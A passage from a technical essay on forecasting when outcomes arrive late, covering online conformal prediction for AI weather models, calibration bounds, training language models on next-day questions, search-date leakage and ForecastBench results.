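The predictor's own decisions can have a similar effect. If a company withholds a model because it was predicted to be unsafe, nobody finds out how the model would have behaved in public use. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) considers agents that must make decisions before they can work out all the relevant facts. It requires a rational agent of this kind to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and to follow the ones that deliver the rewards they predict. In a repeated betting game, such a test may mean one bad round. Testing the hypothesis that a withheld model is safe would mean releasing it, or finding an experiment that gives the same information at lower risk.

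## Weather forecasts whose outcomes arrive after a fixed wait

Weather forecasters rarely have to worry about missing or selectively recorded outcomes. A forecast of Friday's temperature can be checked on Friday, instruments record the temperature whatever the forecaster predicted, and a farmer who acts on the forecast does not change the weather. Weather forecasting therefore shows the effect of a fixed delay with few other problems present. Someone who issues a five-day forecast every morning issues four more before the first can be checked.

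### Widening and narrowing a forecast range

Many weather forecasts are *ensembles*. A model produces, say, fifty forecasts for next Friday, and the spread between them indicates the uncertainty. A forecaster can use the 5th to the 95th percentile of the ensemble as a range that should contain the actual temperature 90% of the time. If the fifty forecasts are too alike, the range is too narrow, and the temperature falls outside it more than one day in ten.

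Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, corrected such ranges with *online conformal prediction*, which widens the stated range after each miss and narrows it by a smaller amount after each hit. The method keeps one number, the padding c, which it subtracts from the lower end of the range and adds to the upper end. Let α be the intended share of misses, η the step size, and τ the delay in steps, with one forecast per step. Let err(t) be 1 if the outcome fell outside the range issued at step t, and 0 otherwise. When that outcome arrives,

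c(t + τ) = c(t + τ − 1) + η × (err(t) − α).

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so a miss adds 0.9η to the padding and a hit removes 0.1η. One miss cancels nine hits, so the padding settles only if about one forecast in ten misses. The rule works with any forecasting model because it uses only the stated range and the outcome.

Asch and colleagues applied it to near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation around the globe, using three models: GenCast from Google DeepMind, AIFS-ENS from the European weather centre ECMWF, and NeuralGCM from Google Research, which combines a physics solver with learned components. They replayed forecasts from 2022 to 2024, with a separate correction for each location, variable and lead time. Each location had roughly 1,100 forecasts to check from GenCast, which ran daily, 365 from NeuralGCM, which ran every third day, and 310 from AIFS-ENS, which ran twice a week.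 Most outcomes came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a model, so they are partly estimates.

The uncorrected ranges were mostly too narrow. After correction, average coverage (the share of outcomes inside the range) almost exactly matched the target at lead times from 1 to 15 days. A standard score that penalises both vagueness and error barely changed, so the method did not achieve this coverage by making the ranges uselessly wide.

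Coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days, and within a tenth of a point after about a month. These figures are presumably averages over many locations, because a single location has too few outcomes to measure coverage that precisely. Ten outcomes, for example, can only give a multiple of 10%. The correction also started with a year of past errors from 2021 forecasts. A new forecaster with one series of predictions would probably have to wait much longer.

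Results were worse on extreme days, when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile of the historical record for that place and date. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures without bringing it to 90%, and it barely helped with extreme rain. The theoretical guarantee does not apply to such days. However, poor coverage on days selected by their outcome does not prove poor calibration. In a stable climate, a forecaster who always gave the 5th to 95th percentile of the historical record as a 90% range would be right 90% of the time but miss on every extreme day. A fairer test would select the days on which the forecast gave an extreme a high probability.

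### What the wait adds to the guarantee

Asch and colleagues prove that the rule's long-run miss rate approaches α regardless of the weather. They assume that the outcomes and the uncorrected ranges all lie within an interval of length b, and that the padding starts at zero.

Adding up the updates for T forecasts cancels every intermediate value of the padding and leaves

c(T + τ) = η × (number of misses − αT).

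Dividing by ηT shows that the miss rate differs from α by exactly c(T + τ)/(ηT). The miss rate can therefore be far from its target only if the padding has become very large or very negative, and two facts limit how far it can go:

- Once the padding reaches b, the range covers every possible outcome. Every forecast issued from then on is a hit and pushes the padding down.
- Verdicts on forecasts issued earlier are still on their way. There are at most τ of them, and each can raise the padding by less than η.

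So the padding never exceeds b + τη, and a similar argument limits how negative it can become. This gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (b + τη)/(ηT) = b/(ηT) + τ/T.

The delay appears only in τ/T. The table shows the bound for b = 1 and T = 1,000:

| Delay τ | Bound with η = 0.01 | Bound with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.020 |
| 90 | 0.190 | 0.100 |

With the smaller step, increasing the delay from 1 to 10 barely changes the bound, because most of the bound comes from the time the padding takes to adjust. A larger step shortens that time, but every miss then moves each end of the range outwards by 9% of the span of possible outcomes.

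The bound is also much weaker than the observed performance. For daily five-day forecasts with η = 0.01, it ensures only that average coverage over three years is within about 10 points of the target. Within the seven weeks or so that a leading AI model stays in front, only 44 such forecasts would settle, and the bound would exceed 1, which rules nothing out. (The study's own runs adjust percentiles instead of degrees, with the same step of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

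The way a forecaster uses late outcomes also matters. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analyse a rule in which each outcome updates the setting used for that same forecast, not the latest setting. This splits the record into τ separate sequences. With daily forecasts and a seven-day delay, Monday outcomes would correct only later Monday forecasts. Apart from a small extra term, their bound on the coverage error is proportional to τ. For a 90% range, η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound rises from 0.091 at τ = 1 to 0.91 at τ = 10, which is too large to be useful. Separate sequences may do far better in practice than the bound, but the comparison favours using every outcome to update one shared correction.

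### When delay multiplies and when it adds

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found the same contrast between multiplying and adding for regret, which is how much worse a forecaster does than the best in a comparison group. Delay multiplies their bound on regret in *adversarial* problems, where outcomes can follow any pattern, but only adds to it in *stochastic* problems, where outcomes are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

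In the adversarial case, a forecaster can take a learning method designed for immediate outcomes and run τ copies of it in rotation. Each copy receives the outcome of its last forecast before its next turn, as the method requires, but it learns from only one round in τ. If the original method's regret over n rounds is at most f(n), the copies' total regret is at most τ × f(n/τ). For a typical method with f(n) = √n, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 100 without a wait and 10 × √1,000, or about 316, with τ = 10.

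An adversary can make this loss unavoidable by changing the outcome only once every τ rounds. The forecaster must then make all τ predictions in a block before seeing any of its outcomes, and incurs the loss from the same mistake τ times. This is a milder version of the coin game from the previous section, with blocks of constant size instead of ever longer ones.

When outcomes are independent, the adversary loses its advantage because last week's outcome is as informative about tomorrow as yesterday's. Joulani and colleagues store outcomes in a queue for each option. When the learning method selects an option, the forecaster uses a stored outcome if there is one, and otherwise keeps choosing that option until one of its outcomes arrives. The delay adds loss only through repeated use of poor options during the wait. Suppose there are two options, the worse one's loss is 0.2 higher per use,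 and at most nine outcomes are outstanding. The delay then adds at most 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to the expected regret, however many rounds follow.

If delays vary randomly, their effect depends on the largest number of verdicts outstanding at once. For independent delays averaging ten rounds, Joulani and colleagues' formula puts the expected maximum over 1,000 rounds below 42. The delays must not depend on the outcomes, a condition that often fails for faults in deployed systems. Delays that grow without limit cause the trouble already described for logical induction. Joulani and colleagues have matching lower bounds only for problems in which the forecaster learns how every option would have done.

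The delay is an added term in the guarantee for conformal prediction, even though the guarantee allows adversarial outcomes. This is possible because coverage is easier to repair than regret. A forecaster who has missed too often can issue very wide ranges until average coverage recovers. To reduce accumulated regret, the forecaster would have to do better than the best strategy in the comparison group.

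### How long past errors stay relevant

Whether a ten-step wait is long or short depends on how long forecast errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt express this as the *delay-to-memory ratio*, r = τ/L, where τ is the wait in steps and L is the number of steps over which errors stay related. In their simplest simulation, each error is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Errors k steps apart then have correlation φ^k, which equals e^(−k/L) with L = −1/ln φ. For φ = 0.95, L is 19.5 steps. An outcome that arrives after 5 steps reveals an error whose correlation with the current one is 0.77. After 40 steps, the correlation is only 0.13.

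The simulations used delays from 1 to 40 steps and scored 90% ranges by their width plus a penalty for misses (lower is better). With independent errors, delay made no difference because past errors did not help predict the next one. With strongly correlated errors (φ = 0.99) and a delay of one step, the score was about 2.3, compared with 4.15 for independent errors of the same overall size. Part of that gain came from ranges that were too narrow and covered only 83–86% of outcomes. The advantage had largely disappeared once r passed 1, and from about that point the best step size was usually close to the smallest one tried.

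Plotting the scores against r instead of τ removed about 79% of the scatter between different values of φ. In another simulation, where the size of the errors persisted but their direction did not, it removed 46%, and there was no clear threshold at r = 1. The ratio r also did not account for how bad the worst stretches were, and it is undefined for a single abrupt change. All these results come from artificial errors with a known L, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

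Suppose the errors of someone forecasting AI progress had a memory of 49 days, one typical release interval. A five-day question would have r = 0.10, and its outcome would arrive while 90% of the correlation remained. A 90-day question would have r = 1.8, with about 16% of the correlation remaining. The 90-day outcome would still help assess the forecaster's record, but it would be a poor guide to the next correction.

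Average coverage can also hide a failure during the wait. If 50 forecasts after a sudden change miss half the time and the other 950 miss 7.9% of the time, the overall miss rate is still the intended 10%. El Halabi and Brandt therefore also report the worst error in any run of 100 or 250 forecasts.

### When nobody can follow every forecast

Instruments record the temperature every day at little extra cost. But a hospital following up patients, or a team of experts grading a model's answers, can track only a limited number of cases at once. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) studies a forecaster with K slots for pending predictions. If a prediction has no slot when its outcome arrives, the forecaster never learns that outcome.

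The method chooses at random which predictions to follow and for how long, then gives extra weight to the outcomes it observes. For example, if a prediction had a one-in-five chance of being followed until its outcome arrived, that outcome counts five times. On average, this compensates for the outcomes the method misses.

With unlimited slots, the coverage error due to delay is at most (d + 1)/T, where d is the longest delay, however the individual delays vary. With K slots, the bound is proportional to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)). For d = 10 and T = 1,000, this expression is 0.1 with one slot and about 0.02 with five, compared with a d/T of 0.01. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the proven bound is about 6.4 times the K-slot figure. Following everything would take eleven slots, but a number of slots proportional to ln(T/d), which is 4.6 here, is enough to restore the unlimited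 rate up to a constant factor. If the delays are random with a known distribution, their average replaces d.

The cases to follow need to be chosen at random, without regard to how they will turn out. Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* that the observed data alone cannot determine coverage on rounds whose outcomes are never observed. Random choice makes it possible to draw conclusions about the cases that aren't followed, which a grading team could not justify if it followed the easiest ones.

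### Why correct coverage is not yet calibration

A forecaster who uses conformal prediction fixes the probability, for example at 90%, and adjusts the claim until it is true often enough. In most forecasting, somebody else fixes the claim, such as "Friday will be warmer than 30°C", and the forecaster can adjust only the probability. A temperature range is easy to widen, but a claim such as "this safeguard will hold for a year" can't be widened in the same way. Someone who knows nothing about the weather could also be right exactly 90% of the time by giving a range that includes every possible temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossible range on the tenth.

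Asch and colleagues run the correction at many levels, so that 50% ranges contain half the outcomes, 80% ranges contain four-fifths, and so on. The resulting ranges can be used to work out a probability for "warmer than 30°C". But the guarantee applies only to averages over all days, so on days when this probability is 20%, the temperature may exceed 30°C more or less than a fifth of the time. For example, 90% ranges that miss on 5% of winter days and 15% of summer days could have the correct average coverage but be wrong in both seasons.

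Research on *sequential calibration* concerns how well a forecaster can meet the stricter standard in the worst case. In each of T rounds, the forecaster states a probability while an adversary who knows the whole history chooses the outcome, and both see the result immediately afterward. The forecaster tries to keep the calibration error defined at the start low.

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can hold the expected error to the order of T^(2/3). Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, describe a short proof by Sergiu Hart. It supposes that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy and so can calculate the true probability of each outcome. The minimax theorem for two-player games makes this assumption harmless, although it does not provide a practical algorithm. The forecaster rounds each true probability to the nearest of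 about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values, which causes two kinds of error:

- Rounding shifts each forecast by at most about 1/T^(1/3), or T^(2/3) over all rounds.
- If the rounds are spread evenly, each value receives about T^(2/3) of them, and chance moves its count of true outcomes by about the square root of that, T^(1/3). Over T^(1/3) values, this again comes to T^(2/3).

With 1,000 rounds, the grid has ten values with about a hundred outcomes each, and the average error per round is around 0.1. A finer grid would reduce the rounding but leave fewer outcomes for each value.

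The exponent remained at 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) reduced it by an unspecified constant in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. They say that their argument, like Hart's, does not yield an efficient algorithm, but that separate work by Zhang in 2026 gives a polynomial-time algorithm with an unspecified exponent below 2/3.

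There are also limits on how much further the exponent can fall. Independent tosses of a fair coin already force an error of order √T. Qiao and Valiant constructed an adversary that forces at least T^0.528, and Dagan and colleagues raised this to T^0.54389, even for an adversary that ignores the forecaster's predictions. Dividing each rate by T gives the average error per round, and setting that equal to 0.05 shows how many rounds each would take if all constants were 1:

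| Case | Exponent | Rounds for an average error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 0.5 | 400 |
| Worst case, best lower bound | 0.544 | about 710 |
| Worst case, best explicit upper bound | 0.663 | about 7,200 |
| Worst case, Foster and Vohra | 0.667 | 8,000 |

The constants are not actually 1, so these round counts are useful for comparison but don't predict how many rounds a forecaster will need. For example, if a forecaster always gives a coin toss a 50% chance, the expected error is about 0.4 × √T, so reaching an average error of 0.05 takes only 64 rounds. Even so, the gap between 400 and 7,200 rounds indicates how much a forecaster gains from knowing that outcomes are independent. Lowering the exponent from 2/3 to 0.663 saves only a tenth of the rounds.

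Bad forecasts can also have a low calibration error. Qiao and Valiant describe a forecaster who gives 50% to a series of coin tosses and then faces outcomes that are certain. Suppose 300 tosses produce 140 heads, ten fewer than expected. If the forecaster knows that the next twenty outcomes will all be heads but still says 50%, the record becomes 160 heads out of 320, and the calibration error falls to zero. The Brier score would penalize each of those twenty forecasts by 0.25, whereas forecasts of 100% would have incurred no penalty.

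All these rates assume that each outcome is known immediately. With a five-day delay, a forecaster could run five copies of a calibration method in rotation, and the total error would be at most the sum of the copies' errors. On the same assumption about constants, reaching an average error of 0.05 would take five times 7,200, or 36,000 daily forecasts, which is about 99 years. Weather forecasters do not need that long, because the weather does not react to what they publish. AI developers, by contrast, can read a forecast that their safeguard will fail and strengthen the safeguard before the forecast's closing date.

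## Language models trained on questions that resolve the next day

A weather station's readings can be used to check one forecast a day for one town. A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so its developer can check hundreds of its forecasts in one evening, on temperatures, football matches, share prices and official statistics. The delay between each forecast and its outcome is still about a day.

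### A day in FutureWorld

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains language models this way. Programs gather upcoming events from 72 websites and turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. This yields about 2,047 candidate questions a day. A language model screens out questions that have no publicly checkable answer, are trivial or would be unsafe to publish. The system keeps 500, balanced across subjects. Within each subject, it groups questions with similar text and keeps one from each group.

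The rest of the cycle takes a little over a day:

1. At 20:00 the model in training receives the 500 questions. It makes four separate attempts at each one, and has to search the web at least once before giving a probability. FutureWorld stores the searches, the reasoning and the answer.
2. At 20:30 the next day, FutureWorld looks up the outcomes at the original sources.
3. Each stored attempt receives a reward of −(p − z)², where p is the stated probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.
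4. A *reinforcement learning* step compares the four attempts at each question, and makes the model more likely to search and reason as it did in the better ones.

Each new batch of questions goes out half an hour before the outcomes of the previous batch arrive. If the model answers promptly, it makes Tuesday's predictions before it can learn from Monday's outcomes. Those outcomes first affect its predictions on Wednesday, so in practice the correction takes two days.

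On average over five days, FutureWorld could not find 35.65% of the answers at the scheduled time, because a source had not yet published them or the event had been postponed or cancelled. Waiting one more evening would have cut the missing share to 20%. Han and colleagues nevertheless discard every question that has no answer at the scheduled time, which leaves about 322 of the 500. The loss is unlikely to be random. Government records can lag by a day or more, so the model gets more practice on subjects whose results appear quickly.

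### What eight days of training changed

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for eight consecutive days. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested all the copies on the same set of next-day questions. They measured accuracy (counting any probability of 50% or more as a "yes"), the Brier score and the *expected calibration error*. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped the predictions into ten equal bands of probability, found the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band.

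Accuracy generally rose over successive rounds, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. Han and colleagues report these results only as curves, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size. The final versions also did better than the untrained models in most subject areas. In a separate four-day run with Qwen2.5-3B, larger daily batches generally improved performance.

All the copies faced the same day's questions, so the comparison between them is fair, but anything unusual about that day could have affected it. A model can also improve on all three measures without learning anything about individual events. Suppose 80% of the questions resolve "no", as might happen with many narrow temperature ranges, and an untrained model answers 50% to everything. Its accuracy is 20%, its Brier score 0.25 and its calibration error 0.30. If it learns to answer 20% to everything,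 these become 80%, 0.16 and zero. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list this kind of problem among the main difficulties of such training, because a model can earn rewards without learning to reason properly. Learning how often template questions come true is real knowledge, but it is of little use for questions from another source.

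### Replaying events that have already happened

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events and hiding the results from the model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) cut off a collection of news articles at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw only articles from before the cutoff. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the answers from later news. The researchers dropped any question that Gemini could not settle with high confidence.

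The training set contained 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025, whose outcomes arrived days to several weeks later. At 32 questions per update, one pass through the set takes 160 updates. A live system with 322 usable outcomes a day would need sixteen days to collect as many, and if the questions took three weeks to resolve, it would also have to wait three weeks for the first usable outcome. Replaying past questions with known outcomes adds no delay beyond computing time.

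The reward was the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The comparison included Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times larger that had not received this training.

| Test questions | Model | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
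|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (293) | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Generated (500) | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The untrained 32B model was barely better than answering 50% every time. Asking it seven times and taking the median hardly helped, so the gain from training did not come from averaging out random variation in its answers.

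Chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated predictor an expected calibration error of about 0.06 on 293 questions and about 0.045 on 500, if its predictions were independent and spread evenly over the ten bands. The trained model's 0.060 on the generated questions is therefore close to the lowest value that could be expected. Its 0.104 on Metaculus suggests that some miscalibration remains.

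Better calibration seems to explain only part of the lower Brier score. If the calibration gap were the same in every probability band, miscalibration would have added 0.218², or about 0.047, to the untrained model's Metaculus score and 0.104², or about 0.011, to the trained model's. The difference of 0.036 is a little over half of the 0.068 improvement. The rest would come from discrimination, the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones.

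All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the data and the trained model, which lets others check the result.

Both systems are trained with GRPO, which rewards each attempt at a question according to how it compares with the other attempts at the same question. Turtel and colleagues only subtract the group's average reward. The usual version of GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which can push a model toward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two attempts give it 70% and 80%. The second attempt's Brier score is worse by 0.01 on average, so subtraction alone favours the first. After division, the better attempt in a pair always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the margin. The 80% attempt scores better whenever the event happens,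 which is 70% of the time, so training pushes the probability up. Han and colleagues report normalising the rewards within each group, which normally includes this division. Their models' calibration still improved, but eight days may be too short to reveal the effect.

### Leaked answers and old news

In replay, a model can succeed because the answer has leaked into its evidence. Turtel and colleagues reduce this risk by using a fixed set of articles and excluding those without a clear publication time, so their model never learns to search for information itself. Training that skill appears to be worthwhile. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained on prediction-market questions to search as well as forecast. Its calibration error fell by 31%, and it made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8.

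Letting a model search while it forecasts past events is risky, however, because search engines do not reliably hide later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, restricted to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also leak information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before the pandemic prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only later.

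*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions and found that leaks were pervasive and substantially inflated forecasting scores. In an audit of 2,272 search results, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that a second, automated filter caught 320 of 341 leaks. The filter also removed 577 clean results, and 1.5% of the results it let through still contained leaks. At that rate, a model that read ten results per question would see at least one leak on about 14% of questions, assuming leaks occurred independently. A language model identified the leaks in this audit, and no human checked its judgments. Leaks during training could teach a model to rely on search results more than it should when the answer really is unknown.

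Live questions avoid these leaks because their answers don't exist yet. But a model answering them can still look up betting odds, which Han and colleagues acknowledge may give it an advantage. A model that copies good odds will be well calibrated on questions that have a betting market, but perhaps only on those.

A model may have memorized events from before its knowledge cutoff, the latest date its original training data covers, and this also limits replay. If the cutoff was 180 days ago, one-day questions can start on almost any day since then, but 90-day questions must start in the first 90 days to have resolved by now, and one-year questions cannot be replayed at all. Starting a one-year question before the cutoff does not help, because the model may have memorized events from part of that year. Replay therefore shortens the wait for questions lasting days or weeks, but helps least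 when the model is new and the question is long. Lee and colleagues suggest adding past events that a model recalls poorly, or counterfactual events. However, poor recall is hard to verify, and the outcome of an invented event is not a ground-truth label.

The automated resolver also makes errors, which Turtel and colleagues treat as noise because the resolver never sees the predictions, so the model cannot learn to influence its verdicts. But random errors also shift the probabilities that earn the best reward, as the formula for wrong verdicts showed. If the resolver misjudges 2% of events, a model that is certain and correct does best by answering 98%. Under the log score, an answer of 99.9% loses 6.9 points when the resolver wrongly marks it as false, but gains only about 0.02 over an answer of 98% when the resolver marks it correctly.

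Finally, replay trains a model on a world that has since changed. Turtel and colleagues tested on questions from February 2025 onwards, right after their training period, so their results are little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. The models in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) scored around 50 overall and lost roughly two to three points between the first and last test periods. This modest decline may partly reflect harder test periods.

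### How many useful verdicts a day

FutureWorld's 500 questions a day look like plenty compared with the benchmark of 323 independent verdicts per probability level. The useful number depends on how many of the questions share a cause. As a rough guess, suppose they fall into fifty groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The formula for correlated verdicts then gives

500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 500 / 5.5 ≈ 91 effective verdicts a day.

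If the predictions are spread evenly over ten probability bands, each band receives about nine a day and reaches 323 in about 36 days, or five weeks. This is less time than a leading AI model typically remains the top model, which is about seven weeks.

The calculation assumes the group size, the correlation and the even spread. It also assumes that every question settles and that different days are independent. The next table changes these numbers in turn, using FutureWorld's figure of 64% for outcomes that arrived on time.

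| Questions that settle | Groups | Correlation within groups | Effective verdicts a day | Days to 323 in each band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 50 groups of ten | 0.5 | 91 | 36 |
| 64%, with gaps spread evenly over the groups | 50 groups of about six | 0.5 | 87 | 37 |
| 64%, with whole groups missing | 32 groups of ten | 0.5 | 59 | 55 |
| All 500 | 50 groups of ten | 0.1 | 263 | 12 |
| All 500 | 10 groups of fifty | 0.5 | 20 | 165 |

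Losing a third of the outcomes makes little difference if the losses are spread across all groups, because the remaining questions provide most of the same information. If entire groups are missing, for instance because one agency publishes late, the wait grows to almost eight weeks and no longer fits within a typical release interval.

FutureWorld selects one question from each cluster, which should make large groups of related questions less likely. But it compares only wording, so it could still select questions about share prices, currencies and gold, which could all move on the same evening after a surprise interest-rate decision. Whole days may also be unusual. When Han and colleagues gave a harder set of questions to several leading AI systems on four consecutive days, all the systems did much worse on the third day. The researchers attribute such swings to changes in the mix of questions,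 since markets close and sports fixtures cluster at weekends. If all of a day's questions share such an effect, only questions from more days will help average it out.

The five-week estimate also assumes that the predictor stays the same. A model that updates every evening will have gone through about 36 versions by then, so the combined record doesn't exactly measure any one version's calibration. A developer who wants to know whether the current version is calibrated has to stop training it or keep testing a saved copy. Training can start to help much sooner, because each outcome improves the model on average, even when there are too few outcomes to measure the improvement in every band.

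### From tomorrow's temperature to next year's safeguard

The main objection to training on overnight questions is that they are the wrong ones. FutureWorld's examples include pig prices, a Japanese football match and the words Google executives will use on an earnings call. But someone deciding whether to release an AI model wants to know, for example, whether its safeguards will hold for the next year.

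A forecaster who is well calibrated on one-day questions can still be far off over a year. Suppose a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. Its chance of failing at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. If the daily chance is 0.2%, the yearly figure is 52%. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 0.2% is off by only a tenth of a percentage point each day, which is too small for an ordinary calibration test to detect. Measuring a daily rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 independent outcomes. At 91 a day, that is more than five months of FutureWorld's output, even if every question were about safeguards. The daily rate may also rise as attackers learn, and one-day forecasts from the first week would not show this.

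Outcomes are generally harder to predict further in advance. Across the prediction-market questions in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Brier scores were generally better for predictions made closer to the resolution time, when more information was available. Poor calibration may also do more harm in longer-range forecasts. *LEAP* (2026) compares a baseline that tends to be overconfident in one option with a method that spreads its probabilities more cautiously. The cautious method's advantage grew with the time between gathering the evidence and learning the outcome.

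A direct test of transfer would train a model only on questions that settle within days, then measure its calibration on questions that take months. The existing evidence is less direct. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* reports that its two specially trained models scored 49.3 and 56.4 on short horizons, but 43.7 and 52.3 on long ones. GLM-5.3, a general model without that training, scored 48.9 on short horizons and 57.4 on long ones. These results are consistent with the concern that training helps most at short range. But GLM-5.3 is a different model and may have been better at long-range questions regardless of training, and the scores measure the quality of price forecasts rather than calibration.

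Turtel and colleagues mixed questions lasting days with questions lasting weeks and report one result for all of them, so their figures can't be broken down by how long questions took to resolve. They do show that calibration can carry over to questions from another source, since the model never saw a Metaculus question in training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) likewise finds that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions from the news became better calibrated in other domains. For predictions about events up to 2028, the paper checks only whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. A model that gives an event 20% and its opposite 80% passes this check even if such events happen 60% of the time. Earlier research found that consistency correlates with forecasting skill, so passing is evidence of accuracy but not proof. *LLM-based Agents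 for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that no one has tested whether this kind of training transfers to expert tournaments or to betting with real money.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that when a trained model was applied to a scientific field it had not seen, it kept its calibration but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Something similar could happen when a model trained on next-day questions forecasts further ahead. The training could correct general overconfidence, such as saying 95% when 75% would be right, which does harm at any horizon. It would not teach the model which safeguards are weak. If the model gives 80% for both a strong safeguard and a weak one, it would be little help with a release decision that depends on telling them apart, even if 80% is right on average.

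The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat a record on overnight questions as proof of calibration on slower ones, but a weaker reason not to train on overnight questions. A developer can train on overnight questions and test the model on a smaller set of slower ones. About twenty outcomes from the slower set can be enough to reveal serious overconfidence, provided they are close to independent.

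## Forecasts about AI progress that take months or years to resolve

Some forecasters already work on questions that are much more relevant to deciding whether to release an AI model than forecasts of tomorrow's pig prices are. They estimate how long a programming task AI systems will be able to complete by December, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. These questions take months to decades to resolve, and most are still open.

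### A test with waits from a week to ten years

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of how well language models forecast. Every night an automated system collects questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other five are databases, which the system uses to fill in question templates, such as whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The paper reports a bank of 6,435 questions. Every two weeks the system issues a set of 1,000, and developers have 24 hours to submit their models' answers.

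Half of the thousand questions are pairs of other questions in the set, for which a model must give a probability for each combination of answers. Each database question requires eight forecasts, for 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days and three, five and ten years ahead. The ForecastBench Team (2025) puts the total at about 11,250 forecasts per set, or 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32), where the numbers in brackets are the forecasts needed for a market question, a market pair, a database question and a database pair. All of these forecasts concern the same 500 underlying questions.

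A leading AI model stays in front for about seven weeks. Only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts come due in that time, and they make up a quarter of the forecasts on database questions. The first round took place in the summer of 2024. Its one-year forecasts had come due by December 2026, but its three-year forecasts won't come due until mid-2027 and its ten-year forecasts until 2034. Market questions settle when the original site settles them. Until then, Karger and colleagues score forecasts on them against the crowd's latest forecast, which is not the actual outcome.

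Models have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ForecastBench. In the first round, the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had a Brier score of 0.096, and the best model in Lee and colleagues' summary had 0.122. By October 2025 the scores were 0.081 and 0.101, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, which means that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time.

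Failing to detect a gap is weaker evidence than showing equal skill. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. The market questions are also flawed because forecasters receive the current market price with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found none that beat this price after allowing for the number of tests.

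A contest with live human opponents had a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been 20 points. The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

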